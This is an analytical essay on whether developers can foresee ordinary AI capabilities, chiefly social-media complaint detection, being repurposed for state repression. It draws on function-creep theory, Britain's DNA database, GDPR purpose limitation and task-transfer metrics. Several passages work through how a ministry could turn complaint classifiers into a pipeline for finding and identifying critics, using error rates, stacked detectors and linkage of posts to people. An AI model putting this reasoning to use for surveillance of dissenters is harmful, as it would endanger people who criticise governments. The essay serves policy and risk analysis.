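# Predicting when ordinary AI capabilities will be used for repression

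## What it means to repurpose an AI capability for repression

Complaint detection automatically finds text in which someone says that reality fell short of what they expected. Companies use it to pick out the online posts about them that need a reply. It is one of many ordinary AI capabilities that a government could also use against its critics, since software that finds complaints about late parcels seems easy to adapt to find complaints about the police. It is harder to say whether developers can predict this change in use, because the answer depends on buyers and governments as well as on the technology.

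*Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras, 2019) was the first systematic study of identifying complaints in computational linguistics. It uses a definition from earlier linguists, that a complaint "presents a state of affairs which breaches the writer's favorable expectation". By this definition, a customer who writes politely that a necklace ordered over a week ago has not arrived is complaining. A message that only expresses bad feeling, such as "You suck", is not a complaint because nothing in the words points to an expectation.

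The three researchers listed 93 customer-service accounts on Twitter, collected posts that those accounts had answered, and labelled 1,971 of them by hand. They found 1,232 complaints in nine domains: food and drink, clothing, retail, cars, services, software, transport, electronics and other. They then added 1,478 randomly chosen tweets and trained several classifiers (programs that sort inputs into fixed categories) to separate complaints from everything else.

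Their best classifier reached a macro F1 of 79 out of 100. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged posts that are complaints, with recall (R), the share of complaints that the program flags. It is calculated as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either number is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 for complaints with the F1 for non-complaints. A program that labelled every post "not a complaint" would be right about 64% of these posts but score only 39, because its F1 on complaints would be zero. A year later Jin and Aletras (2020), in *Complaint Identification in Social Media with Transformer Networks*, raised the score to 87 on the same data with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text.

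Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues wrote that their work could be useful to linguists, psychologists, chatbot developers, and organisations or brands that want to serve customers better. They concluded that companies could use such a model to gauge popular opinion cheaply around "a product launch or policy proposal", and that future work might study complaints in politics, for example to predict people's stance in elections. The original paper therefore already considered applying the model to public affairs, as a form of opinion research.

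### From an airline to an interior ministry

Suppose people are complaining about an interior ministry, which runs the police in many countries, instead of an airline. The input is still a short public post and the output is still one of two labels. The definition of a complaint isn't tied to a particular party, so "I waited five hours and nobody called me" is a complaint whether the writer was in an airport or a police station. The 2019 data include posts to two arms of government, India's Ministry of Railways and the British tax authority. Some of the words that best marked a complaint, such as "not", "my" and "still", have nothing to do with commerce, but commercial words such as "customer" and "charged" would help less.

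A public body that reads complaints may be doing its ordinary job. *NLP based grievance redressal system for Indian Railways* (2021) describes railways ministry staff who answer passengers on Twitter around the clock, about problems such as a water leak on a platform, and proposes software to process the posts. *What does the public want their local government to hear?* (2025) presents classifiers that find comments calling on local governments in Michigan to act. *Leveraging Unstructured Data to Detect Emerging Reliability Issues* (2016) explains that customer complaints like those the US road-safety regulator holds can give early warning of defects.

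*AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, for a classifier that sorts Russian-language appeals inside a government agency. Average handling time fell from 22.5 to about 10 minutes, with an official confirming or correcting every suggestion. Beskorovainyi led the product's development and gives no sample sizes for the timings, so the saving is best treated as approximate. The classifier's categories, which matter more here than the time saved, come from Russian federal law. One of them, the "application", covers both requests for help and criticism of public bodies. A developer who refused to build anything that reads criticism of the state would have to refuse this system too, and citizens would wait longer for answers.

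People write differently when the ministry wants to punish them for complaining. The posts in the 2019 sample went to help desks that invited complaints and replied to them, but someone who fears the police has good reason not to tag them in a post. Jin and Aletras looked at 50 complaints that their best model had missed and attributed 26% of the misses to implicit wording and 14% to irony. Both are natural choices for a careful critic. In China, decoding internet users' slang and coded language often takes deep cultural familiarity, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

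The base rate, the share of all posts that are complaints, also changes. Jin and Aletras's model missed about 15% of complaints and wrongly flagged about 10% of other posts. If a million posts mentioned the ministry and one in a hundred was a complaint (a figure chosen only for illustration), a model with those error rates would catch about 8,500 of the 10,000 complaints and wrongly flag about 101,000 other posts, so roughly one flag in thirteen would be right. An airline avoids most of these false flags by reading only what people send to its help account, where 62% of the sampled posts were complaints. A ministry that scans everything must either pay people to check the flags or accept that it will pursue many people who said nothing against it.

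The largest difference is outside the software, in what each institution needs after finding a complaint. An airline needs a booking number so that it can send an apology or a refund, whereas a repressive ministry needs the writer's name and address.

### Capability, task and repression

A capability is something an AI system can do, regardless of who uses it or why. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a technical paper on language models, sets a test for whether a model has one: the behaviour must be measurable, stay above a baseline across many similar inputs and prompts, and survive small changes of wording. A task is a capability tied to a stated input, output and purpose. For example, finding complaints is a capability that can be used for different tasks, such as finding complaints about an airline so that staff can reply, or finding complaints about a ministry so that police can question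 the writers.

Repression is the use of state power, or power backed by the state, to punish or deter peaceful dissent, association or identity. Scholars and lawyers define it differently. In *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, Earl, Maher and Pan count any action or policy that raises, or is meant to raise, the costs of activism or protest. Scientific American reported that their review covers local police forces, companies and powerful individuals as well as authoritarian governments. European export law is narrower. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), internal repression includes torture, disappearances, arbitrary detention and other major violations of human rights. Deleting a protester's posts counts as repression under Earl and colleagues' definition, but might not on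 its own count under the Council's.

A capability is dual use if it can serve both acceptable and harmful ends. *Thorny Roses* (2023) surveyed language-technology researchers about which uses of their own tasks could be problematic, giving the deliberate use of a model out of context as an example. Their answers included government surveillance and the oppression of social groups. Dual use makes it possible to repurpose a capability, that is, to use it for an end other than the one its maker built or sold it for. This can happen in a single purchase or through the gradual widening of a system's uses, which scholars call function creep.

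### Three relations between a harmless task and a harmful one

Some pairs of tasks, such as content moderation and censorship, use the same computation and differ only in the input and how the output is used. A platform that uses a language model to flag posts that break its own rules could also use it to flag posts that break a government's rules. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats the spread of the first use as a sign of the potential for the second. Censors can also look for the same complaints that a conscientious government would want to find. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes 133,000 examples prepared for a model that flags sensitive content, including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who were shaking down business owners.

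A capability can also be one component of a larger system. Beskorovainyi's classifier is part of a platform that also merges duplicate appeals and looks up earlier replies. A system for finding critics would have to collect posts, classify them, link accounts to real people and send someone to their homes, and a complaint classifier does only the second of these. Research with innocent aims can supply other parts. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues planned to identify the target of each complaint and the social and demographic traits associated with complaining. In *Analyzing the Intensity of Complaints on Social Media*, Fang, Zong and colleagues (2022) scored 3,103 complaints from the Chinese platform Weibo by intensity and used the scores to improve estimates of how popular a post would become. A company would use such a ranking to decide which angry customers to answer first, but a censor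 could use it to decide which posts to delete first.

The link can be looser still, when the harmless work makes a harmful tool cheaper to build. Labelled data are expensive, and the 2019 experiments give some idea of how much data from other domains can help. The classifier scored 41.5 on posts about cars when it was trained only on the 67 car complaints. It scored 80.9 when complaints from the other domains were added, using a method that adjusts for differences between domains. For clothing, however, adding data from other domains lowered the score from 76.2 to 72.5. All nine domains were consumer services, so these figures are weak evidence of how much airline data would help with posts about a secret police. Anand, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *An Iterative Approach for Identifying Complaint Based Tweets in Social Media Platforms*, expected their method for transport complaints to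 work in other fields if the word lists were changed.

Repurposing a general language model takes even fewer steps. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a user who asks a model to flag any text that criticises the government. The paper also warns that a classifier built from a few examples might reduce the cost of identifying dissenters.

A developer needs different information to judge each of these relations. Where the computation is the same, reading the specification carefully may be enough to see the danger, and a formal test of whether the tasks are equivalent can make that reading more rigorous. Judging a component requires knowing what else the user owns, and judging a shortcut requires knowing what the user would have spent without it.

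### Four questions inside one

Asking whether developers can predict repressive use involves four questions: whether the capability would work for that use, whether a repressive user would obtain it, whether it would add anything to what that user already has, and whether the developer could have known all this before release. Discussion tends to stop at the first question, perhaps because an engineer can answer it at a desk. But a great many tools would work for repression, including a spreadsheet used to keep a list of dissidents.

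Who can use a capability depends on how its developer releases it. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues put their data and code online, so any ministry could download them for free. A company that runs complaint detection on its own servers can refuse a customer, at least in principle. Many firms sell this kind of service as social listening, the commercial monitoring of public posts about a brand or organisation, and their customers already include US immigration agencies.

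Whether the capability adds anything depends on the state. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes existing censorship as often crude and easy to evade, so a language model could improve it a lot. The evidence from China is less clear. The leaked examples sort content into 38 categories, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025). Some analysts take them as a sign that software is replacing thousands of human censors, though the exact origin of the data is unknown. The Carnegie Endowment finds that software does the first scan and people still make the final judgments. Either way, a state with its own models and trained censors gains almost nothing from a public set of tweets about airlines and shoe shops, while a police force with no engineers might gain a good deal from a finished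 product with a search box.

The law and the research literature point in different directions on what a developer could have known. EU export rules generally treat items for marketing or "user satisfaction" as free of the relevant risk, so an ordinary complaint detector would fall outside the controls. Under the Council of the European Union's guidelines, exporters of surveillance products that the rules do cover should ask whether the product could become a component of a repressive system. They should also watch for warning signs, such as a buyer's ties to a government with a record of abuse. Exporters must notify the authorities only when they have positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and a theoretical risk does not count. CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, called the exclusion of theoretical risks a possible loophole.

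By 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* had named the detection of political dissent as a possible use of these models, and added that further analysis was needed to establish how likely it was and in what circumstances. This prediction covered a whole class of models, so a developer could not use it to work out which government would do this or with whose product, and a decision to sell or withhold usually depends on those facts. A vendor can learn some of them from the contract, the customer's name and perhaps a sales call in which the customer explains what they are looking for, but researchers who post a dataset online have no customer to ask.

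## Theories of function creep and what they predict

Surveillance scholars have described function creep, the gradual widening of a system's uses, for decades, mostly in databases older than modern AI. A developer who doesn't know who will buy a complaint classifier could still learn from how those databases changed, if theories of function creep can predict which systems will change as well as explain past changes.

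### What makes an expansion creep

Most writers on technology and surveillance used the term "function creep" without defining it until Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". A system's proper activity is roughly the job people understand it to do. The change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of job, and imperceptible if people mistake the new job for a continuation of the old one. Such a change is contestable because people who might have objected never got the chance.

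Koops opens the article by asking why gradual expansion should worry anyone. Agencies find new uses for old systems all the time, and people often call that innovation. According to Koops's abstract for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar : Bert Jaap Koops*, function creep differs because nobody has properly acknowledged or discussed a change in kind. An agency that teaches its complaint classifier a second language has expanded the system's function, and few people would mind. If the agency then starts sending complainants' names to the police, it is using the system for a different purpose, even though the software may have changed less than it did for the new language. If ministers announced this arrangement and won a vote on it, it would hardly be function creep, though the policy might still be repressive.

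Koops proposes that operators regularly assess a system, discuss possible creep, and either justify a change or make it more acceptable. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, objects that this treats creep as an exception, when algorithmic systems "are built to be repurposed". Kornweitz's example is the World Food Programme, which announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis and defence company, to improve its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and punish them. The programme says Palantir never had access to aid recipients' personal data, but the possibility of a new use was enough to put people at risk.

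This objection is stronger for general AI models than for databases, because a language model has no single proper activity to depart from. A published complaint classifier does have one, but if a ministry downloads and repurposes it, the researchers' own copy still does what it did before. A theory about how institutions slowly change their own systems only partly covers this kind of repurposing by a new user.

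### Why systems acquire new uses

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that people often adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. He called this reverse adaptation. An organisation that has built a large technical system looks for a mission to match what the system can do, and may promote the needs it is equipped to serve. Dekkers's *Technology Driven Crimmigration* describes a similar pressure in Dutch migration control, where linking databases to get more out of them leads to demands for more data.

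Money already spent on a system also makes a second use more likely. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, calls one version of this a cost-lowering slippery slope. If a system costs F to build, and a second use would cost a further c and be worth V to the government, building the system for the second use alone is worthwhile only when V is greater than F + c. Once the system has been built for another reason, F is a sunk cost (money that nobody can get back), and the second use is worthwhile whenever V is greater than c. For example, if F is 100, c is 5 and V is 20 (invented figures), the government would lose 85 by building the system for the second use alone, but would gain 15 from that use if the system already existed. The same calculation applies to a published AI model, except that the repressive user never paid F.

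Stored data make it even easier to add a new use. Nelkin and Andrews (1999), in *DNA identification and surveillance creep*, applied the idea to genetic identification. People can later use a stored sample to answer questions that nobody had in mind when it was taken, without going back to the person it came from. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) describes a plainer American case. Prescription-monitoring programmes began as a tool for doctors and other prescribers. Pharmacy boards connected them nationally, state laws then gave the police access to the same records, and in many places the programmes now serve as criminal-investigation databases.

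Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the criminologist Martin Innes wrote about "control creep". In his account, a crisis raises alarm about one threat, and the authorities respond by extending their controls, which then spread to settings that have little to do with that threat. Officials may come to treat exceptional powers as ordinary. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) quotes a Swedish committee that found it "hardly thinkable" to allow surveillance for serious crime in general on grounds as vague as those in Sweden's terrorism law, but a shared sense that terrorism is exceptional is a weaker safeguard than a rule.

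A system's use can also change when it passes to a new user, which is the mechanism closest to the sale or download of an AI capability. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of flood-mapping software that later supports border surveillance, and adds that a label designed for rescue work can also come to mark a security threat. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who says that the techniques companies use to find customers about to change phone provider can also be used to track terrorists. Commercial monitoring products sold to the police are a similar case.

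### The Collingridge dilemma

All these mechanisms take time, which creates a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other institutions depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive. Forecasts of misuse are therefore most useful early, when there is the least evidence to base them on.

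Collingridge advised relying less on forecasting and preferring decisions that people can correct later. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) is an example of this approach. It proposes an identity system for AI agents in China that would let an authority trace an agent's owner when investigating a serious crime. The paper concedes that the authority might extend tracing to minor infractions or routine surveillance, and that no technical protocol can prevent this. The proposal therefore relies on institutions meant to make creep detectable and reversible. A company that hosts its own classifier can also correct a decision to serve a customer by cutting off access, but nobody can recall the 2019 complaint data from people who have already downloaded them.

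### Britain's police DNA database

Parliament passed the Police and Criminal Evidence Act in 1984, when police laboratories worked with fingerprints and blood types. The Act let police take a sample such as hair without consent only if they reasonably suspected the person of a serious crime like murder or rape and a senior officer authorised it. They had to destroy the sample if the person was not convicted. The Human Genetics Commission's *Nothing to hide, nothing to fear?* (2009), a study by the British government's advisers on genetics, traces how later Acts loosened these limits.

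| Year | What Parliament changed | When outsiders could first see it coming |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Police could take mouth swabs without consent for any "recordable" offence, including begging and drunkenness, whether or not the sample would help the case in hand | 1989, when the government confirmed that it was preparing the ground for a database. In 1993 a royal commission proposed a narrower list of offences |
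| 1997 | Police could sample people already in prison for certain serious and sexual offences | With the legislation itself, as far as the Commission's account goes |
| 2001 | Police could keep the profiles of people whom no court had convicted | 2000, when inspectors reported that perhaps 50,000 such profiles were still on file unlawfully |
| 2003 | Police could sample anyone arrested for a recordable offence and keep the profile permanently | About 2001, since expanding the database was by then a publicly stated aim |

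The database opened in 1995. Every step in the table was a public Act, so none was imperceptible in the ordinary sense. The change that fits Koops's definition is larger than any single step. Police had used DNA to check suspects they already had, and they came to use it to find suspects by searching everyone on file. Parliament never voted on whether to establish such a database. By 2009 it held the profiles of about five million people, including more than three quarters of young black men aged 18 to 35.

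Some evidence also supports Winner's mechanism. A retired senior police officer told the Human Genetics Commission that officers now arrested people whom they would once have reported for a summons, partly to obtain their DNA, which they could take only after an arrest. The Commission had heard similar accounts but found them very hard to verify. If these accounts are accurate, the database had begun to change the policing it was meant to support.

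Then the expansion reversed. In *S and Marper*, the European Court of Human Rights criticised the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep the profiles of people whom no court had convicted. Skinner and Wienroth (2019) recount in *Was this an ending?* that the government destroyed about 7,753,000 DNA samples and deleted about 1,766,000 profiles between December 2012 and September 2013. Entrenchment had therefore made change difficult but not impossible. Skinner and Wienroth also argue that stricter deletion helped to secure the database's future by making it easier to defend. The database still exists, and a statutory body, the FIND Strategy Board, oversees it (*Supplementary content*, 2026).

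### From theories to predictors

The theories are easier to test when phrased as questions someone could answer about a system before it changes. Most of the questions below come from the mechanisms described above. The question about loosely defined purposes comes from the Human Genetics Commission, which thought function creep is often possible because nobody has clearly defined or regulated the primary function.

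| Predictor | What to check | British DNA database |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable records | Does the operator keep identifiable data after the first job is done? | Yes |
| Low added cost | Could a second use run on what already exists? | Yes: the same profiles can identify disaster victims |
| Loose purpose | Do the rules allow any "related" use? | Yes: any purpose "related to the prevention or detection of crime" |
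| Second institution | Does another body want access, and could it get it lawfully? | Partly: European plans would have opened it to foreign police |
| Growth as a goal | Does the operator aim for more records or more searches? | Yes, by about 2001 |
| Crisis exception | Do officials relax the limits in an emergency? | Yes, to identify victims of terrorist attacks and the 2004 tsunami |
| Practice ahead of rules | Has the operator already passed a limit without penalty? | Yes, publicly known from 2000 |
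| Difficult exit | Is it hard to remove a record or end a use? | Yes: police guidance was to refuse a first request automatically |

Other systems fit parts of the list. Canada's DNA bank initially focused on violent and sexual offences but covered more than 350 offences after legal changes in 2008, according to the Cape Breton Spectator's *Back to the DNA Bank* (2023). The American prescription databases had reusable records and a second institution that wanted them. So did Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. It was created to help decide which country should handle an asylum claim, and police later gained access to it.

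These cases are weak evidence, since people wrote about them because they had expanded. A fair test would also count systems that met the same conditions and did not expand. Britain's identity card register kept reusable records that other agencies could have wanted, but the government wiped and shredded its disks when it held the details of only fifteen thousand people. In 2009 ministers proposed powers to order data sharing between public databases, including the DNA database, but withdrew the proposal after strong objections. Anyone using the list alone would probably have predicted creep in both cases.

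A predictor is useful only if it is more common among systems that creep than among those that don't. Finding it multiplies the odds of creep by the ratio of the two rates, called the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using made-up rates, that a system has a 20% chance of creeping, or odds of 1 to 4. If 95% of creeping systems kept reusable records and 90% of the others did too, the ratio would be 1.06, and finding such records would raise the chance to only about 21%. If 40% of creeping systems had an operator who had already broken a limit without penalty, against 5% of the others, the ratio would be 8 and the chance would rise to about 67%. No one appears to have measured the real rates, which is unsurprising since, according to Koops, nobody had analysed function creep in depth before 2021.

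The made-up figures illustrate a problem with timing, which is that the Collingridge dilemma applies to the predictors too. Anyone can check for reusable records at the design stage, but almost every database has them. Broken limits are probably more informative, but in Britain the public learned of them five years after the database opened.

### The hindsight objection

In 2009, the Human Genetics Commission wrote that it "should have been obvious" that DNA would become one of the methods police use, but such developments usually look obvious afterwards. A sceptic can say that scholars start with a system that has changed, search its past for a mechanism, and always find one because there are so many to choose from. Kornweitz's claim that creep is how algorithmic systems normally work makes this problem worse, because a theory that predicts creep everywhere gives a developer no reason to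 worry about one product more than another.

*Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data* (2026) responds to a related complaint, that someone with access to an age-estimation model could in principle retrain its last layer to recognise individual faces. The paper replies that the risk of function creep applies to any neural network, so treating this possibility as proof that the model identifies people "proves too much". It also reports that age-estimation models failed on harder face-recognition benchmarks, even when trained with the same setup as a well-known face-recognition system. These results suggest that a second use may work badly even when it seems possible in principle.

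The best reply to the hindsight objection is to look at forecasts made in advance. The sociologist Gary Marx warned of "surveillance creep" in *Now the Techno-Snoopers Want to Get Into Our Genes*, written in the week of California's first DNA conviction in 1989, six years before Britain opened its national DNA database. His warning covered the whole technology, so it deserves only modest credit.

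The 2009 forecasts were more specific. The Commission expected the police to want records from companies that sell genetic tests to consumers, and described how a determined investigator might find a suspect through genealogy websites. It thought this "unlikely to become an efficient investigative strategy". In 2018 Californian police used a genealogy website to identify the man known as the Golden State Killer, and other forces soon adopted the method. The Commission had foreseen the new use but underestimated how well it would work. Liberty, a civil liberties group, warned the Commission of a "tipping point" after which arguments for keeping still more people's DNA would become more attractive. Instead, the government deleted a huge number of profiles within four years.

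Some scholars used one country to forecast what would happen in another. In *It all happened so slowly*, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) studied Norway's DNA database, which had grown considerably in 2008, and looked to England and Wales for signs of where other databases were heading. The method is sensible, but England and Wales soon began to shrink their database.

People with knowledge of a system have named later uses years before they happened, so these predictions were not just hindsight. They were much less reliable at predicting how useful a new use would be and whether a court would stop it. Nobody has kept a full list of failed warnings, so the known successes may make such warnings seem more accurate than they are.

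### Purpose limitation and its exceptions

Data protection law addresses function creep through a principle called purpose limitation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) explains that the organisation must judge whether a new purpose is compatible by its link to the original purpose, the organisation's relationship with the people concerned, and the sensitivity of the data. The regulation also requires it to consider the consequences for those people and any safeguards. An airline that collected complaints to answer them could probably also use them to find out which routes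 lose the most luggage, but it would struggle to justify giving the writers' names to an interior ministry that wanted to punish them.

The regulation treats further use for archives, research and statistics more leniently. European lawmakers kept purpose limitation even though some commentators wanted to abolish it altogether. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), many enthusiasts for big data called the principle outdated because the point of machine learning is to find patterns that nobody anticipated.

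The exceptions for security matter more for repression. The GDPR does not cover national security, and a separate directive governs police work, allowing police to use data for a new purpose if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. Kornweitz argues that broad security mandates let agencies legally override purpose limitation, for example by drawing on immigration records. Lawmakers can also rewrite the purpose. When the European Commission wanted to open Eurodac to the police, it cited cases such as that of a terrorism suspect wanted by the Dutch and identified from German asylum records. Privacy International's *The EURODAC debate* reports that the EU's data protection supervisor did not think the Commission had shown that access was necessary and proportionate. The EU approved police access in 2013.

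Limits on one database can also send the police to another. *Ditching DNA on Demand* (2023) argues that restrictions on the FBI's national DNA database encouraged the growth of state and local databases with far fewer rules, and brought private companies into the field. Some lawyers propose building limits into police software, so that it pauses when a new use may be incompatible with the original one and waits for a person to decide. Kornweitz points out that a pause can hurt people, such as those who need the system to issue their documents.

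Purpose limitation leaves a further gap for AI because it applies to personal data and not to capabilities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the principles most often in tension with AI practice, since developers train models on data that people gave for other reasons. That tension concerns how models are built. If the finished model contains no personal data, a ministry that downloads it and runs it on posts the ministry has gathered itself reuses none of the developer's data. Outside Europe, the GDPR may not apply to the ministry at all.

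## When two AI tasks are the same task

A downloaded complaint classifier is useful to a ministry only if it works on the ministry's own problem. Developers can study this before release, without knowing who the ministry is, by working out what it would take to turn one task into the other. Computer scientists make this kind of comparison using a reduction, a method of solving one problem with a program written for another. For example, finding the median of a list reduces to sorting the list, because you can read off the middle item once the list is sorted. Sorting doesn't reduce to finding the median in the same way, because you can learn almost nothing about the order of the other items from the middle one.

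### A reduction test

Let B be a benign task and H a harmful one. H reduces to B if there are steps g and h that take little effort and make h(B(g(x))) agree with H(x), within a stated error, on the inputs x that the harmful user has. Step g changes what goes into the benign tool, and step h changes what people do with the output. For example, if B is complaint detection for an airline, a ministry could collect posts that name the ministry (g) and send flagged posts to an investigator instead of a customer-service agent (h). This definition is looser than the one in computer science, where reductions usually have to be exact, and it is more useful for organising an analysis than for measurement.

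The steps g and h must require little money, labelled data and skill. Otherwise every task would reduce to every other, because h could ignore B's answer and solve H by itself. Anyone applying the test therefore has to say how much of each resource g and h may use. It is also better to state both the share of critical posts that the tool misses and the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, because critical posts are rare.

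Complaint detection passes this test only in part. A ministry that wants to find its critics would disagree with some of the labels from even a perfect complaint detector, because complaining and criticising are different. By the definition that Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues used, an insult is not a complaint, and neither is a post that gives only the time and place of a march. But a loyal government supporter who objects to a late passport is complaining. More training data for complaints would not remove these disagreements.

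Changing the subject adds more errors. In the 2019 study, classifiers trained on eight of the nine consumer domains and tested on the ninth had AUCs between 70.3 and 88.2. AUC is the percent chance that a classifier ranks a random complaint above a random post that isn't a complaint, so random guessing would score 50. A classifier trained only on posts about food and drink scored 52.5 on retail. The direction of transfer also mattered. A classifier trained on services scored 74 on cars, but one trained on cars scored 58.8 on services, probably in part because there were more than three times as many posts about services as about cars.

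Reductions between benign and harmful tasks also usually work in only one direction. A classifier that police trained on posts deleted by censors would probably miss most posts about late parcels, so an airline would have little use for it. A developer who asks only whether two tasks seem similar will overlook this, because similarity is symmetric.

Crowd counting has a stricter limit. Station managers use it to prevent crushes, and its output is a single number. Police who want to know when people are gathering in a square can point a camera at the square and set an alarm for more than, say, 200 people. They could remove many false alarms by checking a list of football matches and licensed events. But they can't learn from the count who came. Two crowds of 5,000 produce the same number even if only one includes a particular activist, and no step h can separate inputs for which B gives the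 same output. However, many crowd counters mark the position of every head before adding them up. If the product makes those positions available, police can crop the faces and pass them to a face-recognition system.

Whether a harmful task reduces to translation depends on what other tools the user has. Suppose H is finding criticism of the government in a minority language, and B is translating that language into the official one. The remaining step, h, is finding criticism in the translated text. A ministry that already has a classifier for the official language can do this with almost no extra effort, so translation was all it lacked. For a ministry without one, h is most of the work. The same pair of tasks can therefore pass the test for only some governments, and the translator's developer cannot tell whether it passes for a particular government by studying the translator.

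### What errors cost a brand and a suspect

In this invented example, 1,000,000 posts name an agency and 3% of them criticise it. A detector finds 80% of the critical posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical posts | 24,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Other posts | 48,500 | 921,500 | 970,000 |
| All posts | 72,500 | 927,500 | 1,000,000 |

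Only 24,000 of the 72,500 flags, about 33%, are correct. The detector misclassifies 54,500 posts in total, while a program that flagged nothing would misclassify 30,000. The detector is still far more useful to the agency, because staff can find four-fifths of the criticism by reading 72,500 posts instead of a million.

The invented rates are fairly close to what general AI models achieve on a similar problem. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave four models the written moderation policy of the social media platform Bluesky and had them judge posts that the researchers had also labelled by hand. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the rules. The models found between 58% and 67% of these, and between 31% and 55% of their flags were right. Among posts that Bluesky had already flagged, 84% broke the rules, and about 87% of the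 models' flags were right. The random sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so its percentages are rough. The rules also covered content such as pornography and threats, not criticism of a government.

A brand has to pay staff to review wrong flags. If an employee needs 20 seconds to dismiss each one, 48,500 of them take about 270 hours, and some customers may receive an apology they didn't need. If a ministry questions everyone whose post is flagged, up to 48,500 people who criticised nobody could face an interrogation, a police file or the loss of a job. Most of that harm falls on them rather than the ministry, so the ministry may tolerate error rates that a brand would find too expensive. A developer therefore can't assume that a tool too inaccurate for a fair investigation is also too inaccurate for repression. The ministry's tolerance has some limit, though, because people who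 expect punishment whatever they write have less reason to stay silent.

The ministry could also check the flags with a second detector. If this detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, the ministry would keep 19,200 correct flags and 2,425 wrong ones, so about 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Companies already use staged checks like this for ordinary safety reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower, more thorough model should review.

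### Linking posts to people

None of these flags identifies a person for the ministry to arrest. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues replaced every username with a placeholder before training, so their classifier learned to recognise complaints without information about who wrote them. Linking an account to a person is a separate step that uses other sources, such as phone records, a platform's registration files or an informer.

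Identifying who wrote a post often matters more than the classifier. If the agency in the invented example can identify the authors of only 20% of the posts it correctly flags, it will have names for 4,800 critical posts. Raising the detector's recall from 80% to 95% would increase this to 5,700, whereas raising the identification rate to 60% would increase it to 14,400. A government that makes platforms register users under their real names may be able to identify authors before it buys any AI. A government faced with anonymous accounts on a foreign platform might get little from an excellent detector.

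The result of the reduction test therefore depends on how much the harmful task includes. Finding critical posts may reduce to complaint detection with a tolerable error rate, but finding and punishing critics does not unless the user can already identify them easily.

### Measuring how close two tasks are

Machine-learning researchers measure how tasks are related mainly so that they can reuse trained models and label less data. In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) compared 26 visual tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges, using 4 million images of building interiors. They trained a network for each task, then trained a much smaller network to perform a different task using the first network's internal representation of the image. The small network is similar to step h. The researchers limited its size and training data so that it could succeed only if the information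 it needed was easy to extract.

Their results also show that transfer between two tasks can work better in the less intuitive direction. Networks trained to predict which way a surface faces transferred better to depth than the reverse, even though which way a surface faces can be calculated from depth by taking derivatives. A developer's guess about which tasks a model will suit could be wrong for similar reasons.

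Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, represent each task as a list of numbers. They retrain the last layer of a standard image network on the task, then estimate how much a small change to each part of the network would alter its answers. Tasks that depend on the same parts get similar lists. To predict transfer from task a to task b, they adjust the distance between the two lists for the complexity of a:

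d(a→b) = d(a, b) − α · d(a, 0)

Here 0 stands for a trivial task, and α was 0.15 in their best results. The adjustment counts complex starting tasks as closer, since models trained on broad, difficult tasks often transfer well. *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (2020) applied a similar method to language tasks, and the method usually picked the best or nearly the best starting task.

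Task2Vec measures the distance between tasks without using the meanings of their labels. If an airline sorts posts into "reply" and "ignore", and a ministry sorts the same posts the same way into "arrest" and "ignore", the distance between their tasks is zero. This is sensible for an engineer choosing a model, but the distance can't be used to tell customer service from repression.

The LEEP score comes closest to the reduction test. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) runs labelled examples of a new task through an existing classifier, builds a table of how often each old label goes with each new one, and uses the table to turn the classifier's output into predictions for the new task. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct new label, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. For the invented agency, the table would give a 33% chance of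 criticism for a flagged post and 0.6% for an unflagged one. If each flag is treated as a definite yes or no, the detector would score about −0.08, compared with −0.13 for a detector whose flags were unrelated to criticism.

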